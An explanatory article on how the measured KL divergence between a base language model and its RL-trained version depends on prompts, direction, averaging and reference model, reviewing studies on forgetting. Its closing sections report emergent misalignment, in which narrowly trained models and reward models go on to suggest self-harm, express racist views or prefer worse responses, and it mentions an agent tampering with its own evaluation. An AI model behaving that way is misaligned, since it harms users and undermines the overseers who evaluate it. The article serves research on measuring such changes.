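# How the measured distance between a base model and its RL-trained version depends on the prompts used

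## What does the distance between a base model and its RL-trained version measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the last stages in training a modern language model. Researchers usually measure how much RL changed a model with a single number, the distance between the probabilities the model gave to text before RL and those it gives afterwards, averaged over a set of prompts. In this comparison, the base model is the model that enters RL, and the RL-trained model is the one that comes out. The distance is most often a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Engineers use it to keep training stable, and researchers use it to predict what a model will forget. In debates on AI safety, some people also cite small values as a sign that RL leaves a model's dispositions largely unchanged.

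### Language models and two ways of training them

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The model builds a string one token at a time until an end-of-sequence token closes it. At each step, it gives every token a probability of coming next based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two models can therefore differ in their distributions over the next token at a given prefix and over whole responses to a given prompt.

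In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is given finished responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In RL, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two objectives. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over responses y from a fixed source. RL minimises the average of −A(x,y) log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, where the advantage A is the reward of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt. A bad response can have a negative advantage, in which case training lowers its probability.

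### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it.

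Suppose that only two tokens, "yes" and "no", can follow some prefix. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the RL-trained model gives it 0.5. Then KL(RL‖base) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), about 1.61 nats, while KL(base‖RL) is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5), about 0.64 nats. The gap widens if "yes" was rarer to begin with:

| Base model's probability of "yes" | KL(RL‖base) | KL(base‖RL) | Jensen–Shannon |
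|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

KL(RL‖base) grows without limit as the base model's probability for a token falls toward zero while the RL-trained model keeps producing that token. KL(base‖RL) levels off near 0.69, because samples from the base model rarely contain the token. KL(base‖RL) grows without limit when RL removes something that the base model used to do.

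The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each model's distribution to an even mixture of the two. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) uses this measure to compare models token by token before and after RL. It is symmetric and stays defined when one distribution gives a token zero probability. It also cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so extreme values cannot dominate an average. Because of this ceiling, a token in the table that went from one in a hundred to one in two scores almost the same as a token that went from one in a million to one in two.

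Authors disagree about which direction of KL is "forward" and which is "reverse". Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(base‖RL) "forward", and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise calls KL(RL‖base) "reverse". *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) instead calls KL(RL‖base) "forward". The direction hardly matters for very small changes because, as Shiromani points out, all smooth divergences of this family are then multiples of one another. But in the example above, the two directions differ by a factor of nine.

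### From tokens to whole responses

A simple identity, the chain rule for KL divergence, connects the distance at single tokens with the distance between whole responses. Take a prompt x and a response y of T tokens. Each model's probability for y is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

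Now average both sides over responses that the RL-trained model writes. The left side becomes KL(RL‖base) between the two distributions over responses. On the right, hold a prefix fixed and average over the next token alone: each term becomes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over the prefixes as well gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(\mathrm{RL}\,\|\,\mathrm{base})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

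The response-level distance is thus the expected sum of the per-token distances, a formula that also appears in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). It holds for responses of different lengths as long as the vocabulary includes the end-of-sequence token, as it does in the derivation in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026).

The prefixes in this formula come from the first model in the divergence. The same derivation for KL(base‖RL) uses prefixes from the base model. Choosing the direction of a response-level divergence therefore also determines which model generates the text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) adds that a researcher who starts from per-token distances can combine any divergence with any source of text.

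### What a reported figure rests on

The formula covers one prompt. A published figure is normally an average of such values over a collection of prompts, as Amini and colleagues observe:

$$D=\sum_x q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x$$

Here q(x) is the share of prompt x in the collection, and KL_x is the conditional distance, the response-level distance on that prompt alone. A prompt outside the collection has weight zero. The average distance between two models therefore depends on the prompt distribution, and measured values do differ from one set of prompts to another.

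The measured distance also depends on the text used to compare the two models, which is a separate choice from the prompts. *Sparse but Critical* uses responses that the RL-trained model wrote to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compares both models' predictions at every position. Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to KL(base‖RL) on the prompts of the new task, which by the chain rule compares the models' predictions along responses from the base model. Shiromani uses a fixed corpus of 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code. If RL has taught a model to open with a step that the base model almost never takes, text from the base model will practically never contain that step, so a comparison on that text would miss changes in what the RL-trained model does after it.

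A small per-token distance can add up to a large one over a long response. At 0.002 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 500 tokens and 100 nats over 50,000. A total of 1 nat means that the RL-trained model's own responses are, in the geometric mean, about 2.7 times as probable under that model as under the base model. Both the per-token and the summed figure are correct, so readers comparing studies need to know which one each study reports.

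### Which model counts as the base

The "base" model is often one that has already been trained further after pretraining. Shenfeld and colleagues ran their language-model experiments from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. According to Lambert, the reference model in RL is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. Other projects, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, apply RL directly to the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. A small distance from an instruction-tuned model shows that this round of RL changed little on the prompts used, but it doesn't measure how far the result is from the pretrained model.

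Adding up the divergences from each training stage also doesn't give the total divergence from the original model, because KL divergence is not a distance in the geometric sense. Suppose one stage of training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.1, and a later stage raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. The KL divergence of each newer model from the one before it is 0.144 nats for the first stage and 0.511 for the second, which add up to 0.655. The divergence of the final model from the original is 1.614 nats. A developer who resets the reference model at each stage can therefore report a series of small steps while the total divergence grows much faster.

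### Distance between weights

Comparing the models' weights directly avoids having to choose prompts, but it doesn't show where behaviour changed. The relative weight change is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights, divided by the size of the original weights. Among the released models that Shiromani measured, five RL runs that started from a pretrained model had relative weight changes of 0.0006 to 0.0015, compared with about 0.15 for SFT stages.

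Weight changes of the same size can also have very different effects. Shiromani measured how much a model's outputs move, in KL, along the direction of a training update, and divided this by the figure for random weight changes of the same size. The ratio was about 5 for released SFT stages and between 388 and 1,508 for the five RL runs, though the RL runs had moved the weights far less. Because these figures are per unit of weight change, they do not show that RL altered the outputs more in total, but a tiny weight change is still poor evidence that behaviour barely changed. In *PRISM* (2026), RL from two different starting points produced nearly identical curves of weight change but different final performance.

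Counts of how many weights changed are even less reliable. Mukherjee, Yuan, Hakkani-Tur and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found 68.5 to 96 per cent of parameters unchanged after RL, against 6 to 15 per cent after SFT. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of parameters changed in every variant of Qwen3-14B, including the RL ones. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to register very small updates. When they used 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. In their small image-classification experiment, measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 per cent of the variance in forgetting, while KL(base‖RL) explained 96 per cent. For questions about behaviour, the distance between outputs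 is the better measure, but it depends on the prompts used.

### The KL penalty

RL training often penalizes this distance. The trainer subtracts a multiple of KL(RL‖reference) from the reward, so a response earns less the further the model has drifted from the reference to produce it. In Lambert's description, the current model writes a response to a training prompt, the current model and the reference both score its tokens, and the difference between their summed log-probabilities estimates the divergence. This estimate is noisy and can even be negative. Implementations commonly build it from token-level terms, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains.

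Researchers usually add the penalty because a model optimised too far for an imperfect reward starts to repeat itself, switch languages or produce nonsense. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives a reason more related to safety. If people can never give good feedback on some tasks, staying close to existing data protects against optimising for bad feedback.

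But the penalty acts only on the training prompts, and affects other prompts only through the shared weights. Developers who want to limit how much the model changes on other prompts have to add something else. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI added a training term to keep the probability of pretraining documents high. Some runs have no penalty at all, including those in *RL's Razor* and those that use DAPO, one of the two main RL methods in *Sparse but Critical*.

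### The argument from small distances

The distance between the two models can stay small even when training doesn't penalise it. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL favours solutions close to the base model because it only reweights responses that the model already produces. For a reward that is simply right or wrong, they prove that discarding the wrong responses and keeping the rest gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those that are always right. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, this minimum is ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats for a success rate of one in ten, however long the response. They also extend this result to policy-gradient RL, under idealised conditions that neural networks meet at best approximately. In their experiments, RL reached the same accuracy on a new task as SFT with a smaller shift and less loss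 of older skills.

Token-level evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse but Critical*, more than 83 per cent of positions showed near-zero divergence after DAPO and more than 98 per cent after SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe, while SFT changed far more positions. The Qwen team describes RL as "targeted refinement". Yet the few positions that did change accounted for the accuracy gains. Inserting a small fraction of the RL-trained model's tokens into the base model's text progressively recovered the improvement.

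Byrnes (2026) estimates in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that RL on checkable tasks might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information that training puts into the model, even if it took half of all training compute. The rest comes from imitating text, mostly human, and a model built by imitation follows the human distribution of outputs, including its faults. In the comments, a reader relays the view of a colleague, Ekdeep Singh, that post-training changes little and that KL from the base model is low on pretraining data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a related claim in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

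Together these make a serious case that a model's dispositions should largely survive RL, because they come mainly from pretraining and RL moves the model only a short way from where it started. Byrnes supplies one of the premises but doesn't accept the conclusion. He expects further RL to dilute the niceness that imitation provides, and he takes it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL has already caused trouble. Shenfeld and colleagues measured retained skills on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, but did not test dispositions. Another commenter on Byrnes's post objects that goals and dispositions may take very little information to specify, so the change that matters most could be small in bits.

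A reported distance is an average over a set of prompts. Those prompts may rarely or never include the situations in which dispositions matter most, such as when a user asks for help with a weapon or an agent discovers that it can tamper with its own evaluation. It is still unclear how much the two models can differ in those situations while the average stays small.

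## How much does the distance change from one set of prompts to another?

For the same two models, one ordinary set of prompts can give a distance four times as large as another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pretrained model, on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either RL or SFT. In the RL version, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a correct final answer, with no KL penalty. In the SFT versions, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, written either with long explicit reasoning ("thinking" mode) or without it.

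They then measured the KL divergence between the trained models and the base on two benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 math problems much like the training material. IFEval has more than 500 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

| Model | MATH-500 | IFEval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.084 | 0.019 | 4.4 |
| SFT (non-thinking solutions) | 0.372 | 0.283 | 1.3 |

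The choice of prompts affects the measured distance much more for the RL model than for the SFT model, so it also changes how the two methods compare. SFT moved the model 4.4 times as far as RL did on mathematics and about 15 times as far on IFEval.

A plausible reason is that RL rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, while SFT taught a style of writing that the model then used everywhere. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the RL model wrote one. One of the SFT models deliberated at length about the instructions and produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens. The researchers also checked how the base model would have ranked each token in the responses. In the email, 14 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 of the SFT model's. In a short algebra problem, the counts were 15 and 390.

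Some of the gap between the methods may come from the training settings. The learning rate for SFT was fifty times the rate for RL. The SFT model in the table also moved further from the base model but improved less at mathematics, solving 77.2 per cent of MATH-500 against 87.8 per cent for the RL model.

### What the figures average over

Huan and colleagues do not state the direction of their KL divergence, which model generated the text, or whether they averaged over tokens or whole responses. For their analysis of token ranks, they generated text with the trained model and scored it with the base model. If they did the same for the divergence, the figures are per-token averages of KL(RL‖base), but this is a guess.

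The models' scores make it possible to rule out one reading. The base model solved 60.4 per cent of MATH-500 and the RL model 87.8 per cent. Suppose that we sort all responses into "right" and "wrong" and ignore every other difference between them. Merging outcomes in this way can only reduce a KL divergence, and so can averaging the two models' success rates over the problems. The average response-level KL(RL‖base) must therefore be at least

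$$0.878\ln\frac{0.878}{0.604}+0.122\ln\frac{0.122}{0.396}\approx 0.185\text{ nats}$$

The corresponding minimum for KL(base‖RL) is 0.240 nats. Both minimums are more than twice the reported 0.084. The bound is only approximate here, because the researchers measured accuracy with sampling settings that favour likely tokens, while the reported divergence may have been calculated from the unmodified probabilities. Even so, 0.084 is almost certainly an average over tokens.

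When distance is measured over whole responses, the gap between the two benchmarks also depends on response length. If the RL model's answers to mathematics problems were ten times as long as its answers to IFEval requests, its whole-response distances would differ by a factor of 44 rather than 4.4.

### Mixing the two sets of prompts

Suppose an evaluator averages over only prompts like those in IFEval and MATH-500, and the reported figures hold for each kind. If 95 per cent of the prompts resemble IFEval, the average distance for the RL model is 0.95 × 0.019 + 0.05 × 0.084, or about 0.022. With the proportions reversed, it is about 0.081.

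| Share of mathematics | RL | SFT | SFT divided by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.287 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 0.052 | 0.328 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 0.081 | 0.368 | 4.6 |

The models are the same in every row. Two evaluators could report 0.022 and 0.081 for the same RL run and both be correct, but a reader who saw only the numbers might conclude that the second came from a much more aggressive run.

The calculation gives every prompt equal weight. Software that pools all tokens before averaging gives more weight to prompts with long responses. If mathematics answers were ten times as long as the others, the 5 per cent of prompts that are mathematical would produce 34 per cent of the tokens, and the pooled average would be 0.041 instead of 0.022. Evaluators who use the same prompts can therefore report distances that differ by almost a factor of two, depending on how they average.

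Changing the proportions of the two kinds of prompt can only move the average distance between 0.019 and 0.084. The distance for a third kind of prompt could be smaller than either figure or far larger.

### Changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the models' hidden states, which are the activation vectors a model computes at each layer. They used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to two dimensions, averaged the positions over inputs and layers, and measured the distance between the trained model's average and the base model's.

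For the RL model, this representation shift was 8.5 on mathematics, 3.5 on other reasoning tasks and 36.9 on tasks that need little reasoning, the group that includes IFEval. The internal states moved most on this last group, even though the outputs, as measured by KL, changed most on mathematics.

The two results are compatible, because how much a change in hidden states affects next-token probabilities depends on its direction as well as its size. The KL figure also covers only IFEval, while the representation figure covers a group of tasks.

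The size of the representation shift may also depend on the inputs. Every SFT model in the same comparison, including the standard instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, shifted most on non-reasoning tasks and least on other reasoning tasks. Some of the ordering probably comes from how the base model represents those inputs rather than from anything specific to RL. Not every RL model follows this ordering. A DAPO model built on Qwen2.5-32B shifted by 2.6 on mathematics and 1.1 on non-reasoning tasks, whereas the RL model General-Reasoner shifted by 2.9 on mathematics and 64.8 on non-reasoning tasks.

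Neither measure can replace the other. The SFT model trained on "thinking" solutions had a representation shift of 38.2 on non-reasoning tasks, almost the same as the RL model's 36.9. But its IFEval score fell from the base model's 69.2 per cent to 42.3, while the RL model scored 70.0. A small output distance on some prompts also does not show that the model processes those prompts as it did before. An internal change that barely affects these outputs could affect others more, although the experiment did not test this.

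### Stability across reasoning prompts

The distance looks much more stable across different sets of reasoning prompts. In *Sparse but Critical*, the DAPO and SimpleRL models, both built on Qwen2.5-32B, made almost the same predictions as the base model at most token positions on AIME 2024. The pattern was similar on AIME 2025 and, for DAPO, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A smaller mathematics model also showed the pattern on its training problems.

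The main figures cannot be used to study changes in very unlikely tokens. Before comparing the models, the team kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 70 per cent of the probability, because it sampled responses in the same way. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the RL-trained model gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and the divergence is exactly zero. A token that rose from one in a million to one in a hundred would not register either. The team repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and most positions still showed almost no divergence, so the truncation does not explain the overall pattern.

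The training recipe visibly affected the distance measured on the same prompts. In one comparison, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, with different limits on how far a single update could raise a token's probability. The run with the stricter limit left more positions unchanged, but its largest changes were bigger. Which run counts as closer to the base therefore depends on whether distance is measured by the number of changed positions or by the size of the largest changes.

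*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between RL and SFT for a mathematics model. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the changes in token probabilities from RL clustered near zero, while those from SFT were substantially larger.

### Swapping a few tokens between the models

*Sparse but Critical* tested how much the few changed positions matter by having one model write a response and comparing both models' predictions at each step. Whenever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the other model chose the next token, and the first model continued from the altered text. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

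| RL recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RL-trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens from the SimpleRL model into the base model's output tripled the base model's accuracy, and a similar number of swaps in the other direction removed the whole benefit of RL. On AIME 2025, an average of 13 changed tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3 per cent to over 14, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased, so no single token accounted for the gain.

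Where the models diverged strongly, the RL-trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of cases for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL. This supports the view that RL mostly selects among things the base model might have written anyway, though the team notes that the rare exceptions could still matter for performance.

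These results limit what we can infer from a small distance. Outcomes can change a lot even when the per-token average is low, including on the prompts used to compute that average.

All of these prompts are also reasoning problems with definite answers, the kind the RL runs trained the models to solve. Benchmark scores give some reason for caution about extending the results to other prompts. Huan and colleagues tested a released DAPO model with the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.7 to 57.0 per cent, but its IFEval score fell from 83.8 to 59.8, and its score on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up content, fell from 52.1 to 25.5. These scores are not distances, and a change in answer format could explain part of the fall. Even so, a loss of 24 points on IFEval means that many responses changed enough to affect whether they followed the instructions. The RL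 model with a distance of 0.019 on IFEval had no such fall in its score, so other RL runs may not have such a small distance.

### Distances on a fixed collection of text

Another approach is to skip prompts altogether and compare the probabilities that two models give to the same existing documents. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, did this with 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text for pretraining. Each passage averaged 972 bytes. For every model, they recorded the logarithm of the probability of each passage x. Their estimate of the divergence between models p and p′ amounts to half the variance, across passages, of the difference between these logarithms:

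$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\ln p(x)-\ln p'(x)\big]$$

They then divided by the average length and converted the result to bits per byte. The estimate is the same whichever model comes first. It is large when one model gives some passages a higher probability than the other model does and gives other passages a lower one. If one model gave every passage half the probability that the other did, the estimate would be zero.

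The method makes it possible to place very different changes on one scale:

| Comparison | KL estimate (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds, same small model | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 (median of 66 pairs) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 (median) |

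Fine-tuned models thus stay much closer to their base than to unrelated models. Their median distance of 0.40 is slightly below the 0.44 for 8-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. The two groups contain different models, so this small difference means little. But fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so the similar medians suggest that distance on general text is a poor guide to how differently two models respond to a user. The 66 fine-tuning pairs are not limited to RL, so their median does not isolate its effect.

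These values should not be compared with the per-token figures from other studies, because the models, texts and estimation methods all differ. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token, 13 times the 0.084 for RL on MATH-500, but the ratio can't be used to compare RL with other fine-tuning.

Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from the Pile gave very similar results. This shows that 10,000 passages are enough to measure the distance on that collection. The distance could still be different on other kinds of text, which they say they did not examine.

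### Ordinary conversations

None of these studies reports a distance on real user traffic or public chat logs. IFEval comes closest, but its prompts were included because a program can check the answers, and they may not resemble what people usually ask. Shiromani's fixed corpus includes some chat but does not reproduce the mix of requests a deployed assistant receives.

A developer with access to both models and to conversation logs could measure the distance in everyday use. It would sample prompts in proportion to how often users send them, have the RL-trained model respond, and score the responses with both models. Separate figures for common types of request would be more useful than the overall average alone, because the average would change with the mix of users. If many programmers started using an assistant, for example, its average distance from its base could change without any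 further training. The figures from MATH-500 and IFEval don't show whether the distance in everyday use is closer to 0.019 or 0.084, or outside that range.

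## Does the distance on training prompts predict changes on other prompts?

A small distance on the training prompts often goes with a small average loss of older abilities. There is much less evidence that the distance predicts changes in how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Developers would like it to predict both, because they have the training prompts but can't list every prompt users will write.

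### Forgetting in *RL's Razor*

The best case for a link comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared RL with SFT on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Their RL runs used GRPO, which scores each response against others the model wrote for the same prompt. For each task, they trained dozens of models, varying settings such as the learning rate. They tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including MMLU for general knowledge, HumanEval for coding and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and counted a fall in these scores as forgetting.

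Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting without data from the old tasks, and KL(base‖trained) on the new task's prompts worked best. In the language models, a quadratic function of this distance explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates and point out that the curve's errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit average zero by construction, so this does not rule out other causes.

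The fit was tighter in their image-classification experiment, a toy version of the problem that they could repeat many times. They first trained a small network to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. The network could therefore reach full accuracy in many ways, some close to its original behaviour and some far from it. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. With about 500 runs per method, counting intermediate checkpoints, the quadratic fit reached an R² of 0.96, and the RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. Using KL in the other direction gave an R² of 0.93.

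Two further experiments with the toy network make it less likely that the distance is just a by-product of the training method, because forgetting depended more on what the network learned to produce than on the training algorithm. In the first, the researchers calculated which fully correct answers stayed closest to the original network and used those answers for SFT. This network forgot even less than the RL one. In the second, they used SFT to imitate an RL-trained model, and the copy forgot roughly as little as the model it imitated.

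Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's smaller shift to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses. To test this, they compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two used the model's own responses and two used responses from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with smaller KL than the other two, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

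Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the training. They used a score that equals one when two models represent the same paragraphs as similar to each other. The RL-trained model scored 0.94 against its base, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This is some evidence that RL changes a model less than SFT does outside the training domain, but the score doesn't measure what either model would write.

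### Weaker results in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but the link between forgetting and KL was weaker. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For two small models, they estimated KL(base‖trained) from 100 examples of the training task. The table gives this distance and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. "Self-SFT" trains the model to imitate the base model's own correct responses, and "SFT" trains it to imitate a larger model.

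| Model and method | IFEval KL | Drop | MMLU KL | Drop | Countdown KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, RL | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
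| Qwen 1.5B, RL | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52. A straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variance, though this is not directly comparable with the R² of a quadratic curve. Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger KL does not always mean more forgetting. For example, Llama trained on MMLU had a larger KL with SFT than with Self-SFT but forgot less.

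Much of the weakness comes from pooling different tasks. Across the six IFEval runs, a larger KL always came with a larger drop. The order is less consistent within the other two tasks, and it can reverse between tasks. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing after RL on Countdown with a KL of 70.6. Values in the hundreds are probably totals over whole responses, so some of the difference between tasks may reflect response length.

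The distance is also a poor predictor of which RL runs cause more forgetting. KL varied from 0.4 to 70.6 across the six RL runs, but the drop stayed between −0.6 and 1.6 points. In these data, KL mainly distinguishes RL runs from SFT runs.

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy training explains why RL forgets less. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. But in a simple simulation with bell-shaped distributions, RL also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

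*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the same link in models that had learned new facts. On one dataset, models with a larger per-token KL on the training data tended to lose more of their instruction-following and mathematics ability. On the other, the correlation was often negative. Both results are weak evidence because each combination of model and task had only six runs.

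Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent reasoning tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. RL caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts did not prevent this forgetting, and it made the new tasks harder to learn. They suspect that some earlier studies underestimated forgetting because the models' pretraining data probably included similar material.

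### Why the prompts matter in theory

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting, but it uses the distance on the old task's prompts. Let B be the range of possible rewards on the old task and H the maximum number of tokens in a response. Let D be the average per-token KL(old‖new) on the old prompts, along responses that the old model writes. Then

$$|\text{change in average reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}HD}$$

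The proof first bounds the change in average reward by B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of responses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. Finally, the chain rule replaces the response-level KL with H times the per-token average.

The guarantee is loose even when the distance is measured on the old task's prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and responses have up to 500 tokens. The guarantee then allows the success rate to change by up to 16 percentage points at a per-token distance of 0.0001 nats, and by up to 71 points at 0.002 nats. The formula does not include the new task's prompts, so a small distance on them does not limit how much the success rate on the old task can change.

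The same update can also produce very different distances on different prompts. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence on any set of prompts is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs on those prompts are to changes in the weights. For example, a model might have two weights that act independently, with sensitivities of 100 and 1 on the training prompts and 1 and 100 on some other prompts. Changing the second weight by 0.1 would then produce a distance of 0.005 nats on the training prompts and 0.5 nats on the others.

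In practice, training tends to move the weights that matter for the training prompts, and Luo and colleagues derive a version of this tendency under simplifying assumptions. This is a reason to expect larger distances on training prompts than on others, and it fits Huan and colleagues' finding that the distance was larger on mathematics prompts than on instruction prompts. But many weights affect the model's output on both kinds of prompt, so the tendency doesn't limit how large the distance on other prompts can be.

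### Benchmark scores and conduct

Shenfeld and Chen both try to predict average benchmark scores. These averages can fall because a model has lost knowledge or no longer follows the required format, and they can stay level while its conduct changes. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the five tasks they averaged after each training run, but a ten-point fall on one of these, with the other scores unchanged, would lower the average by only two points.

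*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models, which score responses during RL, on narrowly harmful data. The models then preferred worse responses in domains outside the training data too, but their scores on a general benchmark for reward models did not fall substantially. A measure that predicted only general ability would have missed the change in the models' preferences.

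### Narrow training with broad effects

Those reward models are an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal, in which a model becomes more willing to carry out harmful requests. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist views in answer to questions unrelated to code.

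That experiment and most of the work that followed used SFT. The experiment does not show that RL has the same effect, since SFT can teach responses that the model would almost never have produced itself. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that RL can also cause emergent misalignment, but their experiments on preventing it used SFT.

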